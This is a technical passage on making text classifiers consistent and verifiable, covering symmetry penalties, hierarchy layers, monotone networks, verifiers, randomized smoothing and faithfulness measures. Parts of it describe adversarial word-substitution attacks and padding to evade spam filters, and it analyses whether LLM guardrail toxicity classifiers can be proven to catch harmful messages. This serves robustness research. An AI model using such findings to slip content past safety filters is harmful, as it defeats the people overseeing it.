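Li and colleagues applied this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Contradiction should be symmetric, so if c(P, H) is the probability that sentence P contradicts sentence H, the penalty is

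|log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39. Two probabilities of 0.8 give no penalty, and neither do two of 0.01.

In one study, researchers trained BERT with penalties for breaking rules of symmetry and of transitivity, such as "if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z." In one run, on 100,000 unlabeled sentence pairs, the number that broke the symmetry rule fell from 16,091 to 1,302. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.2% on one standard test set and from 84.0% to 84.2% on another.

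Part of the improvement came from predicting contradiction less often. The number of pairs labeled neutral rose from 60,473 to 83,670, and a pair labeled neutral in both orders cannot break the rule. Among pairs labeled a contradiction in at least one order, the share with a conflicting label in the other order fell less, from 60% to 24%. Violations of the transitivity rule just quoted fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, mostly because the model's predictions met the rule's conditions less often. Among the triples to which the rule applied, violations fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%.

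This may be right for sentences paired at random, most of which are probably unrelated. But Li and colleagues warn that without any labeled examples, the penalties can push every prediction to "neutral." Penalties reduce the violation rate on texts like those used in training, but they don't guarantee consistent predictions on a new text.

Rules can also conflict with each other. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on the inference task with random synonym replacements, so that it would keep its label when the words changed but the meaning did not. They then attacked the model in two ways. One attack replaced words with synonyms until the label wrongly changed, and the other replaced a word with its antonym and succeeded if the label wrongly stayed the same.

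| Training of BERT | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training with synonyms made the model less sensitive to changes of wording in general, including those that reverse the meaning. The balanced version in the last row pulls the vectors of synonym variants together and pushes those of antonym variants apart. It resists antonyms far better but loses more than half of the gain against synonyms. A team that tests only for paraphrase invariance would choose the model in the second row and miss its reduced sensitivity to reversals of meaning. Proving that no allowed replacement changes a label requires different methods, which analyze whole regions of vectors.

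### Output layers that cannot break a hierarchy

For nested labels, a classifier can have a final layer that makes violations of the hierarchy impossible. Suppose the earlier layers give an article P(sport) = 0.4 and P(tennis) = 0.6, and the classifier assigns every label with a probability of at least 0.5. Without the final layer, it would label the article tennis but not sport, which contradicts the hierarchy. The final layer raises P(sport) to the larger of the two probabilities, 0.6, so the article gets both labels.

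Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, build this step into the network. If h_B is the network's own output for class B, the final output for class A is

output(A) = max of h_B over A and all classes below A

This works because every class below tennis is also below sport. The maximum for sport therefore includes every number in the maximum for tennis, plus others, so it can't be smaller. The guarantee holds for every possible input and any threshold that is the same for all classes.

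The layer requires a change in training. Suppose the network scores an article about football 0.3 for tennis and 0.1 for sport. The layer outputs 0.3 for sport, copied from tennis. Ordinary training would raise this output by raising the tennis score, which is wrong for the article, and would leave the network's own score for sport unchanged. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the error measure so that, when a parent class is correct for the article, its score is computed only from classes that are also correct. Training then lowers the tennis score and raises the sport score.

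Among the hierarchical classifiers compared on 20 datasets, the method was best on 17. The only text dataset consisted of 1,648 emails from the company Enron, with 56 classes. On that dataset, the method's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.756, and the next best was 0.724. Building the layer into training also scored higher than repairing the outputs of a finished network on all eight gene-function datasets tested, for example 0.232 against 0.220. The guarantee therefore brought no visible loss of accuracy relative to the rival methods, but those methods also enforced the hierarchy, so these figures do not show whether enforcing it lowers accuracy.

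One risk is that the layer passes an error from a label to its parent. If a report on a lawsuit over a tennis court wrongly gets 0.6 for tennis, the layer also labels it a sports article. Lowering the tennis score to 0.4 would have satisfied the hierarchy just as well. The rule excludes only tennis without sports, so it can't determine which of the other combinations is correct.

Mutual exclusivity between labels is easier to enforce, because a classifier that always picks the single highest-scoring class can never assign two. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the layer for hierarchies to more general rules about labels. None of these layers helps keep labels consistent across paraphrases, because each layer receives the scores for one document and can't compare them with the scores for its rewordings.

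### Weights that can only add evidence

A network is guaranteed to be monotonic if none of its weights are negative and none of its activation functions decrease. Raising an input then cannot lower the output of any neuron in the first layer, so it cannot lower any in the second, and so on up to the score. The biases can have any sign.

In the toy classifier, this means setting the weights of "thanks" and "great" to zero. No word then counts as evidence against a complaint, so adding words can never turn a complaint into a non-complaint. "Great, broken again" now scores −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the classifier catches the sarcastic complaint it used to miss. But the score of "Great kettle, nothing broken" also rises to 0.2, from −2.8, which makes it a false alarm.

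This trade can be worthwhile when someone is trying to evade the classifier. Spammers pad messages with innocent words to get past filters, but padding doesn't help if no word can lower the spam score. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the restriction reduced evasion to exactly 0% for spam and almost 0% for malware. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) started with the same strict rule, then loosened it to try to recover the lost accuracy.

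The guarantee covers only added evidence, so a spammer can still delete or misspell a suspicious word. The guarantee also fails if the program averages word vectors or rescales each text vector to length 1, because an added word then shrinks the contribution of the others.

Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) points out that two negative weights in a row also pass a rise on as a rise, and it uses a solver to check networks whose weights have mixed signs. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) explains that networks with non-negative weights can approximate any non-decreasing function if their neurons are of a suitable kind. With the common ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, input), they can represent only functions that curve upward, so the score can't level off once a message contains enough evidence.

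With dense embeddings, monotonicity in the inputs is hard to interpret in terms of words, since no one can say whether a rise in coordinate 212 is evidence for a complaint. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) imposes monotonicity on selected parts of a language model and reports that this makes the model more robust. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that adding "It also came late" will never lower the complaint score.

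Readers can check such guarantees directly when a classifier is made of explicit rules. Kouzemtchenko notes that when features are either present or absent, a network with non-negative weights amounts to a monotone Boolean function, a rule built from "and" and "or" without "not." The restricted toy classifier is equivalent to "label the message a complaint if it contains 'refund' or 'broken.'" The rule omits "late" because that word is too weak to trigger the label alone and unnecessary when either of the others is present. A reader can see from the rule that adding words never removes the label and that "I want my money back" doesn't receive it. With a large vocabulary, such a rule may be too long to read or fit the data poorly. The decision tree that Martens and Provost fitted to their web-page classifier was hard to read and imitated the classifier poorly.

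### Repair by a solver

A program can also correct a classifier's answers afterward, without changing the classifier. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes two systems that do this for language models, BeliefBank and ConCoRD. BeliefBank stores the model's answers to many questions, along with rules written by people. A weighted MaxSAT solver then flips answers that clash with the others, looking for the set of true and false values that satisfies the greatest total weight of statements. ConCoRD collects several candidate answers to each question and uses a separate inference model to check which are compatible, so no one has to write the rules.

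The sport and tennis example shows what a solver weighs. If the two probabilities are treated as independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| Sport | Tennis | Probability | Allowed by the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | no |
| no | no | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | yes |

A solver that picks the most probable allowed combination finds a tie between adding sport and dropping tennis. It would add sport if P(tennis) were 0.7 and drop tennis if P(tennis) were 0.55. The maximum layer adds sport in all three cases.

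If the rules are strict and do not conflict, the repaired answers obey them, but only for the questions and labels given to the solver together. The answer to a later question can still contradict them. When the rules come from an inference model and carry weights, the solver may break a rule if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for changing an answer. Finding the best assignment can take exponential time in the worst case.

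The effect on accuracy depends on whether the more confident answers are correct. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a 5% improvement for ConCoRD on a set of questions about images. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, removing cycles from the judges' rankings did not help because there were few to remove.

### Consistent answers that are wrong or hard to explain

The constant classifier that labels every message a complaint satisfies paraphrase invariance. It also satisfies monotonicity, because its score never falls. It can only violate a rule that requires some labels to differ, such as the negation rule.

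Real models show a milder version of this. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the model passed the consistency test even though its original answer was wrong. In the clinical study, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had the fewest changes in correctness on MedQA, at 15% of questions. It also tied for the lowest accuracy, at 29%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. A model that gets most questions wrong has few correct answers to lose, and moving from one wrong answer to another does not count as a change in correctness.

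Repair can also hide what the classifier computed. After the maximum layer, the tennis article has a sport probability of 0.6, and the output doesn't show that the network originally gave sport 0.4. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call this delegation, because the network relies on a child class to predict the parent class. In an experiment with two classes of points on a plane, the network delegated the parent's prediction for 0%, 85% or 100% of the points in the child class, depending on how the classes overlapped.

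An attribution for the network's own sport score would therefore explain a number that did not determine the label. A faithful explanation has to include the layer's role, which is to count the article as sport because it counts as tennis, and then explain the tennis score. An engineer who sees only the repaired output may never learn that the sport detector misses tennis articles.

Solver repair makes explanation even harder. When P(tennis) falls from 0.7 to 0.55, the solver changes the sport label from yes to no, although the sport score stays at 0.4. If the solver handles many questions together, the model's output for one question can flip the final answer to another, and then no selection of words from the original text can explain the change.

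## Proving that a decision survives rewording

Consistency tests and training penalties use rewordings that someone has written or generated. Customers will think of others, so a guarantee has to cover texts that nobody has tried. The usual method is to draw a region around the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings, then try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the region the same label.

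Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the example of proposed laws that would require a chatbot to tell users who ask that it is not human. The classifier that detects this question has to recognize "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" and many other wordings.

Let R be the region, c the correct class and s_c(x) the network's score for class c at the vector x. The claim to prove is

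for every x in R and every other class j: s_c(x) > s_j(x)

The simplest region is a ball, which contains every vector within a distance ε of the sentence's own vector. Another is a box, which allows each coordinate to vary between a lower and an upper limit. Both contain infinitely many points, so running the classifier on examples can refute the claim but cannot prove it. A verifier is a program that tries to prove it. A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false claim. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time.

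### Bounds and case splits

Interval bound propagation is the fastest method. It starts with the range of each input coordinate and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the claim is proved.

Interval propagation ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose x varies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes max(0, x + 1), another computes max(0, x), and the score is the first minus the second minus 0.5. The two x's cancel, so the score is always 0.5. But interval propagation computes each neuron's range separately, getting 1 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. It then combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second and gets a worst score of 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. No x produces that combination, so the failure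 is a false alarm. Such errors accumulate, and Casadio and colleagues note that interval bounds can no longer prove anything useful in networks with more than about ten layers.

Linear bounds keep the formulas x + 1 and x instead of just their ranges, so the x's cancel. Some slack remains where a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, because that range includes the bend in max(0, x), which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines.

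A solver can remove this slack by treating the two sides of the bend as separate cases, each of which is linear. The answer is then exact, but n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds first, split a neuron into two cases only if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat.

### Why the bounds loosen in transformers

BERT and most current language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. An ordinary layer multiplies each uncertain number by a fixed weight, which keeps a linear bound linear. But the product of two uncertain numbers is a saddle-shaped surface, which no flat bound fits closely everywhere.

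Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from two flat upper bounds. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, these are

qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound gives −1, the exact product, and the second gives 3. At q = 1 and k = −1, the first gives 3 and the second gives −1. Using whichever bound is lower at each point would be more precise, but the result would no longer be flat, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the network. The earlier method that Liu and colleagues compare with always used the same bound.

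They instead use a weighted average of the two bounds, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for each product. Every such average is a valid bound, so any proof is sound whatever the value of α, though a poor choice can cause a false alarm. Their program adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or the program stops without one.

They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, they let the vector of a single word move and measured the largest distance for which the verifier could prove that the label stayed the same. The new bounds helped little with one layer, but the provable distance was up to 3.6 times as large as before with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. These are the best cases, but the gains grew with depth, as one would expect if slack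 in each attention layer loosens the bounds in the next.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the original one on many altered copies of a message and returns the most common label. The method does not need bounds on the network's internal values. In the basic version for text, each copy keeps s of the message's n words, chosen at random, and masks the rest.

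Suppose an attacker replaces d words. Any copy that masks all the replaced words is the same as it was before the attack. The share of copies that keep at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most Δ. With two classes, the winner cannot change if its share minus Δ is still above one half.

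The message about the kettle has 11 words. If each copy keeps three of them, replacing one word affects 27% of the copies and replacing two affects 49%. If 95% of the copies count as complaints, at least 68% still do after any one replacement, so the label stays the same. After two replacements the guaranteed share is 46%, so the certified radius is one word. For longer texts, the program has to estimate the shares from a random sample, and the guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence.

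Smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it scales much further than methods based on bounds. In the studies Casadio and colleagues list, smoothing is used on text classifiers with up to about a billion parameters, and bound propagation on ones with up to about a million. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, whose weights are not public. Its program first reduces a text to its most informative words, then makes 1,000 copies with some words replaced by synonyms. It discards the copies whose meaning differs too much from that of the main group and chooses the most common label among the rest. At 95% confidence, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews and 3.51 for news stories. Masking alone, on texts shortened in the same way, gave 1.24 and 2.78.

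But the synonyms weaken the proof, which requires each altered copy to depend only on the words that were kept. A synonym of a hidden word depends on that word, so an attacker who replaces the word can change copies that the proof treats as unaffected. Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable predictions are when the meaning stays the same. A factor below 1 gives a larger radius, but justifying it requires knowing how the classifier behaves on texts the attacker has not yet written.

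Even a flawless certificate of this kind covers the wrong set of texts for paraphrase invariance. It allows any replacement of d words, so a review certified for one word keeps its label when "great" becomes "terrible." For a short review, that may prove that the classifier makes a mistake. The certificate does not cover changes in length, so it cannot guarantee that "I want a refund" gets the same label as "I want my money back," which has one more word. It also applies to the voting classifier, not the original one.

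### Regions that contain real sentences

When a verifier works with a region of vectors, most points in the region are not the vector of any sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many vectors but hardly any new texts. This problem, called the embedding gap, also limited the guarantees of La Malfa and colleagues.

Casadio and colleagues measure two quantities. Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalizability is how well the verified regions capture rewordings that were not used to build them. When the regions are balls around training sentences, improving one quantity worsens the other. A tiny ball is easy to verify but contains almost no other sentence, while a ball large enough to contain new sentences often also contains points that the classifier mislabels.

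They therefore build regions from meaning instead of distance:

1. Generate rewordings of a sentence by changing characters, changing words, and having language models rewrite the whole sentence.
2. Turn the sentence and its rewordings into vectors with a fixed embedding model.
3. Draw the smallest box around these vectors, after rotating the axes so that the box fits more tightly.

The ideal shape would be the convex hull, the smallest region that contains the points and every line segment between any two points in the region. Computing it exactly is infeasible in high dimensions, so boxes are used instead.

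Casadio and colleagues tested the method on two collections. One has 6,800 queries, some of which ask whether the speaker is a robot, and the other has 2,917 medical and non-medical questions. The classifiers were small networks with roughly 10,000 parameters that took sentence embeddings as input. The boxes built from rewordings were more verifiable and more generalizable than balls. The researchers compared volumes and found that the improvement came partly from a better size and partly from a better shape.

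The training method also affects how verifiable a classifier is. In robust training, a program searches each region for the point where the classifier does worst and trains the classifier on that point. Searching boxes built from rewordings generally made networks more verifiable than searching balls or adding the rewordings to the training data. Rewordings from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences, helped most, even when the regions to be verified were built in other ways. This suggests that the benefit comes from searching regions that reflect meaning, not just from having more examples.

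The embedding can also place sentences with different meanings close together. One of the queries was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna reworded it as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, leaving out whether the listener is human. If the vector of the reworded question lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and recommend reporting how often it happens. They also use human judgments and automatic similarity measures to check the rewordings.

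### A text benchmark that verifiers have solved

Casadio and colleagues turned this work into a benchmark, safeNLP, for an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The network takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The same design was trained separately on the robot and medical questions. There are 1,080 instances, each of which asks whether every point in one box gets the positive label, with a limit of 20 seconds. Results for four of the tools are:

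| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 |

Two tools settled every instance, so verification is no longer the obstacle at this size. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote one of them, Vibecheck, over two months. About 61% of the boxes contained a point that the network mislabeled, even though the networks had been trained to resist attacks within such boxes.

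SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the claim with linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs. False claims were therefore easy to refute here, but most of the proofs needed a more elaborate method.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. On this benchmark, the organizers penalized two other established tools, NeuralSAT for 86 answers and nnenum for 54, because those answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output checkable proofs.

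The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where the allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. On two image transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 instances, while another tool, ACT, proved all 200. The competition included no text transformers.

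### Boxes around toxic messages

One way to handle larger models is to verify only their last step. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a message into a final vector x, computes the linear score w · x + b, applies the sigmoid and flags the message if the result is above a threshold.

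They ran 10,000 messages labeled harmful through each classifier and drew a box around the final vectors. If coordinate i varies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest score in the box is

lowest score = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

As with sufficient sets for linear classifiers, all the coordinates can take their worst values at once, so if the score at that corner of the box is above the threshold, the score is above it everywhere in the box. The check is exact and takes a single pass over the coordinates, even for a model with 8 billion parameters. It stays exact when the box is rotated to fit the samples more tightly, because the same rotation can be applied to the weights.

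Every box configuration failed for all three classifiers, including one that sorted the samples into clusters and gave each cluster its own box. Lowering the threshold so that the classifier caught all 100 harmful messages in a test set did not change this result. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes.

### What a failing box means

A small example shows why this conclusion does not follow from the failure alone. Suppose a classifier has weights (2, −1), a bias of 0 and a threshold at a score of 0. Two harmful samples have the vectors (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8). Their scores are 0.4 and 1.2, so the classifier catches both. But the smallest box around them also has a corner at (0.2, 0.8), where the score is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the box fails.

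The convex hull of the two samples is the line between them, and it contains no failure. This is true of any linear score. A point in the hull of samples x₁, …, xₙ is an average Σ λᵢxᵢ, where the λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Its score is

w · (Σ λᵢxᵢ) + b = Σ λᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)

which is the same average of the samples' scores. If every sample scores above the threshold, so does every point in the hull. A failing box therefore means one of two things. Either the classifier misclassifies at least one of the samples, or the failing points all lie outside the hull, where there may be no text at all.

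Rotating the box would fix this example, because a box aligned with the two samples is just the line between them. But with three samples that are not in a line, every box has corners outside the hull, whatever its angle. The problem becomes extreme in many dimensions. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, as in BERT, and they are independent, normally distributed and equally important to the score. Among 10,000 samples, the most extreme value of each coordinate is nearly 4 standard deviations from its average. At one corner of the box, all 768 coordinates take their most unfavorable values at once, and the score there is more than 100 standard deviations below its average. Real coordinates are not equally important, so the actual gap is smaller, but a box can easily fail even when the classifier gets every sample in it right.

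Kezins and colleagues found misclassified samples among the 10,000 harmful messages. The lowest outputs were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. One of the missed messages is a list of insults about women. Kezins and colleagues argue that these errors confirm the failures are not artifacts of the boxes' shape. Any box around a misclassified sample has to fail, but running the classifier on the samples is enough to reveal these errors. For the clustered boxes, it is unclear from the reported failures whether a missed sample or an empty corner was responsible.

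The failing corner also doesn't show whether a real rewording would change the decision, because Kezins and colleagues cannot turn the corner back into a message. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the final vector of a GPT-type model almost surely identifies the text it came from, but a corner of a box may not come from any text.

### Coverage as a probability

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds, called Gaussians, fitted to the harmful samples. They calculated how much of each cloud lies above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with the share of 100 harmful test messages that each classifier caught at its usual threshold.

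| Classifier | Test messages caught | Coverage, usual threshold | Coverage, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The coverage figures rank the classifiers differently from the test. For BERT, the calculation used a single Gaussian with the same average and spread as the samples, which the linear step turns into a bell curve with the same average and spread as the samples' scores. The 55% is therefore the share of harmful samples that would score above the threshold if their scores followed that curve. Counting the samples above the threshold would give the actual share. The gap between 55% and 86% suggests that the scores are not bell-shaped or that the 100 test messages differ from the 10,000 samples.

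At the lower threshold, the BERT classifier reaches full coverage but also flags 59 of 100 harmless test messages. Llama's coverage stays at 80% only because its two thresholds are the same, so this is not a sign of stability. Llama's Gaussians also ignore correlations between coordinates because 10,000 samples are too few to estimate them all. Ignoring them can distort the spread of the scores.

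### What a passing box would guarantee

If a box had passed, the guarantee would apply to every message whose final vector lies inside it, so its usefulness would depend on what share of new harmful messages fall there. Kezins and colleagues measured this share with boxes built from 9,900 samples. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of new harmful messages, and the one for Llama contained 23%. They attribute the difference to Llama, the larger model, spreading harmful messages over a wider area.

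The number of axes could explain much of it. On any one axis, a new sample has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier 9,900. If the axes were independent, a box spanning these ranges would contain about 86% of new samples with GPT-2's 768 axes and about 44% with Llama's 4,096.

A more basic limitation is that checking whether a new message is inside the box requires running it through the transformer to compute its final vector. One more multiplication then gives the score itself, so the guarantee is no longer needed. To cover messages that nobody has run, a certificate must also include a proof of where their vectors will land. That requires bounds through the whole transformer, which Liu and colleagues can so far compute for small changes to one word in networks of up to six layers.

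## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Verifiers cannot yet handle the large transformers behind many text classifiers, so researchers usually check explanations by experiment. They change the document, run the classifier again and check whether the result matches what the explanation implies. For example, if "refund" and "broken" are the reasons for a label, deleting them should lower the classifier's confidence in that label.

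### Deleting a rationale and keeping only a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed the two most widely used measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that select parts of a text as their reasons. Both measures apply to a rationale R, which is a subset of the document's words. If p(x) is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for document x, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

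sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

All three probabilities are for the class predicted for the full document, even if the altered text gets a different label. A high comprehensiveness score is evidence that the prediction depended on the chosen words, and a low sufficiency score is evidence that those words are enough to produce it. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread because a sufficient rationale gets a low score.

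For the message about the kettle, the toy classifier gives a probability of 0.924. Without "refund" and "broken," the score falls from 2.5 to −0.7 and the probability to 0.332, so the comprehensiveness of {refund, broken} is 0.592. With only those two words, the score is 2.2 and the probability 0.900, so the sufficiency is 0.024. Other rationales for the same message compare as follows:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
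|---|---|---|
| refund, broken | 0.592 | 0.024 |
| refund, late | 0.499 | 0.066 |
| broken, late | 0.302 | 0.193 |
| kettle, came | 0 | 0.655 |
| Average over all 55 pairs of words | 0.093 | 0.508 |
| refund, broken, late | 0.742 | −0.028 |
| All 11 words | 0.655 | 0 |

Sufficiency can be negative because the three words "refund," "broken" and "late" make a stronger complaint without "thanks" than the full message does.

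This kind of sufficiency is much weaker than provable sufficiency, because it depends on the result for only one altered document. The set {refund, broken} has nearly perfect sufficiency, but adding "great" to the message changes the label even though both words are still there.

In the table, adding "late" to {refund, broken} improves both scores, so a method that selects more words will often look more faithful. The whole message has a sufficiency of 0 and a higher comprehensiveness than {refund, broken}, but it is useless as an explanation. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same number of words. It also includes random rationales of that length, because removing even two random words lowers this message's probability by 0.093 on average.

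Definitions and names vary between papers. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original probability, which would change 0.592 to 0.641. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity," a word other researchers use for how easily an explanation changes.

### When the two measures rank rationales differently

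On the toy classifier, the two measures never disagree about which of two rationales for a message is better. Let s be the score of the full message, b the bias and K the summed contribution of the words in R. Deleting R leaves a score of s − K, and keeping only R gives b + K. If σ is the sigmoid function, then

comprehensiveness = σ(s) − σ(s − K)

sufficiency = σ(s) − σ(b + K)

For a given message, s and b are fixed. As K grows, comprehensiveness rises and sufficiency falls, so the rationale with the larger K is better on both. If we count label changes at a fixed threshold instead of drops in probability, two rationales can tie, but their order cannot reverse, because both labels also depend only on K.

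The argument requires each word to contribute the same amount whatever other words are present. It fails for the version of the toy classifier that adds 4.0 when "great" and "broken" occur together. That version gives "Great, broken again" a probability of 0.769. These are the scores for two one-word rationales:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.219 | 0.751 |
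| again | 0 | 0.500 |

"Great" scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting it lowers the probability. "Again" scores higher on sufficiency, even though it has no weight, because "great" on its own is strong evidence against a complaint. Neural networks often combine words in this way, so the two measures can easily give different rankings for them.

### Deletion curves

An attribution gives every word a number, so a tester has to decide how many of the top words to treat as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either taking as many words as people marked on average in the same dataset, or deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaging the drops.

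Plotting the probability against the number of deleted words gives a deletion curve. If the ranking is faithful, the curve should fall early, leaving a small area under it. Many papers report the area between the curve and the original probability instead, so that higher is better. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, calculate it by deleting one word at a time until none of the N words are left:

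area = (1/N) Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top i words)], for i = 1 to N

They also delete the words in the opposite order, starting with the least important, and call the resulting average "sufficiency". A low value means that the lowest-ranked words hardly affect the classifier's output.

For the message about the kettle, deleting "refund," "broken" and "late" first, then the seven words with no weight, and finally "thanks" gives an area of 0.680. Swapping "refund" and "late" in the ranking lowers it to 0.634. If the message contained 89 more words with no weight, the two areas would be 0.735 and 0.730. The same error would change the area less because most steps would delete words that have no effect. Edin and colleagues suggest that this is why normalizing the scores changed results less on long texts than on short ones.

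They normalize because the best attainable area differs from model to model. Their simplest example has two linear models with four features, all present. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the first model's output and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the second's. These contributions are exactly correct attributions, but they give an area of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature. On short Yelp reviews, the highest area any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and around 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so an area of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

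The remedy is to normalize each score by finding the lowest and highest possible areas for that model and text, then reporting where the actual area falls between them. Trying every order of deletion is practical only for texts of up to about a dozen words, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer ones. On five datasets, normalizing mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. It changed the ranking of models much more, with correlations as low as 0.25. Raw scores can therefore reasonably be used to choose between LIME and SHAP for one classifier, but not to conclude that one classifier has more faithful explanations than another.

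### Agreement with people is a separate score

ERASER includes seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. The documents range from pairs of short sentences to reports of medical trials averaging 4,761 word pieces. The marked passages allow a second set of scores, which DeYoung and colleagues keep apart from comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

- For selected passages, one score counts a passage as a match if its overlap with a human one exceeds half of the words that either contains. Another compares the selections word by word.
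- For attributions, the score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the words that people marked are near the top of the ranking.

These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The table gives some of the benchmark's original results for classifiers built on BERT. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over the different numbers of deleted words. e-SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for the inference task.

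| Data and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI, attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI, gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI, LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
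| e-SNLI, random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. On e-SNLI, a comparison with random words was needed to show that attention did worse than chance. The words with the most attention had a sufficiency score of 0.583, against 0.487 for random words, and a lower score means the words support the prediction better.

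The gap was widest for the medical trials. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the human rationales, while random scores got 0.014. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as the −0.001 for random scores. That classifier was not built on BERT and performed poorly, so there may have been little to find with any explanation method. Even so, someone who looked only at the highlighted words would have thought the explanations were excellent.

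### Predicting the size of a change

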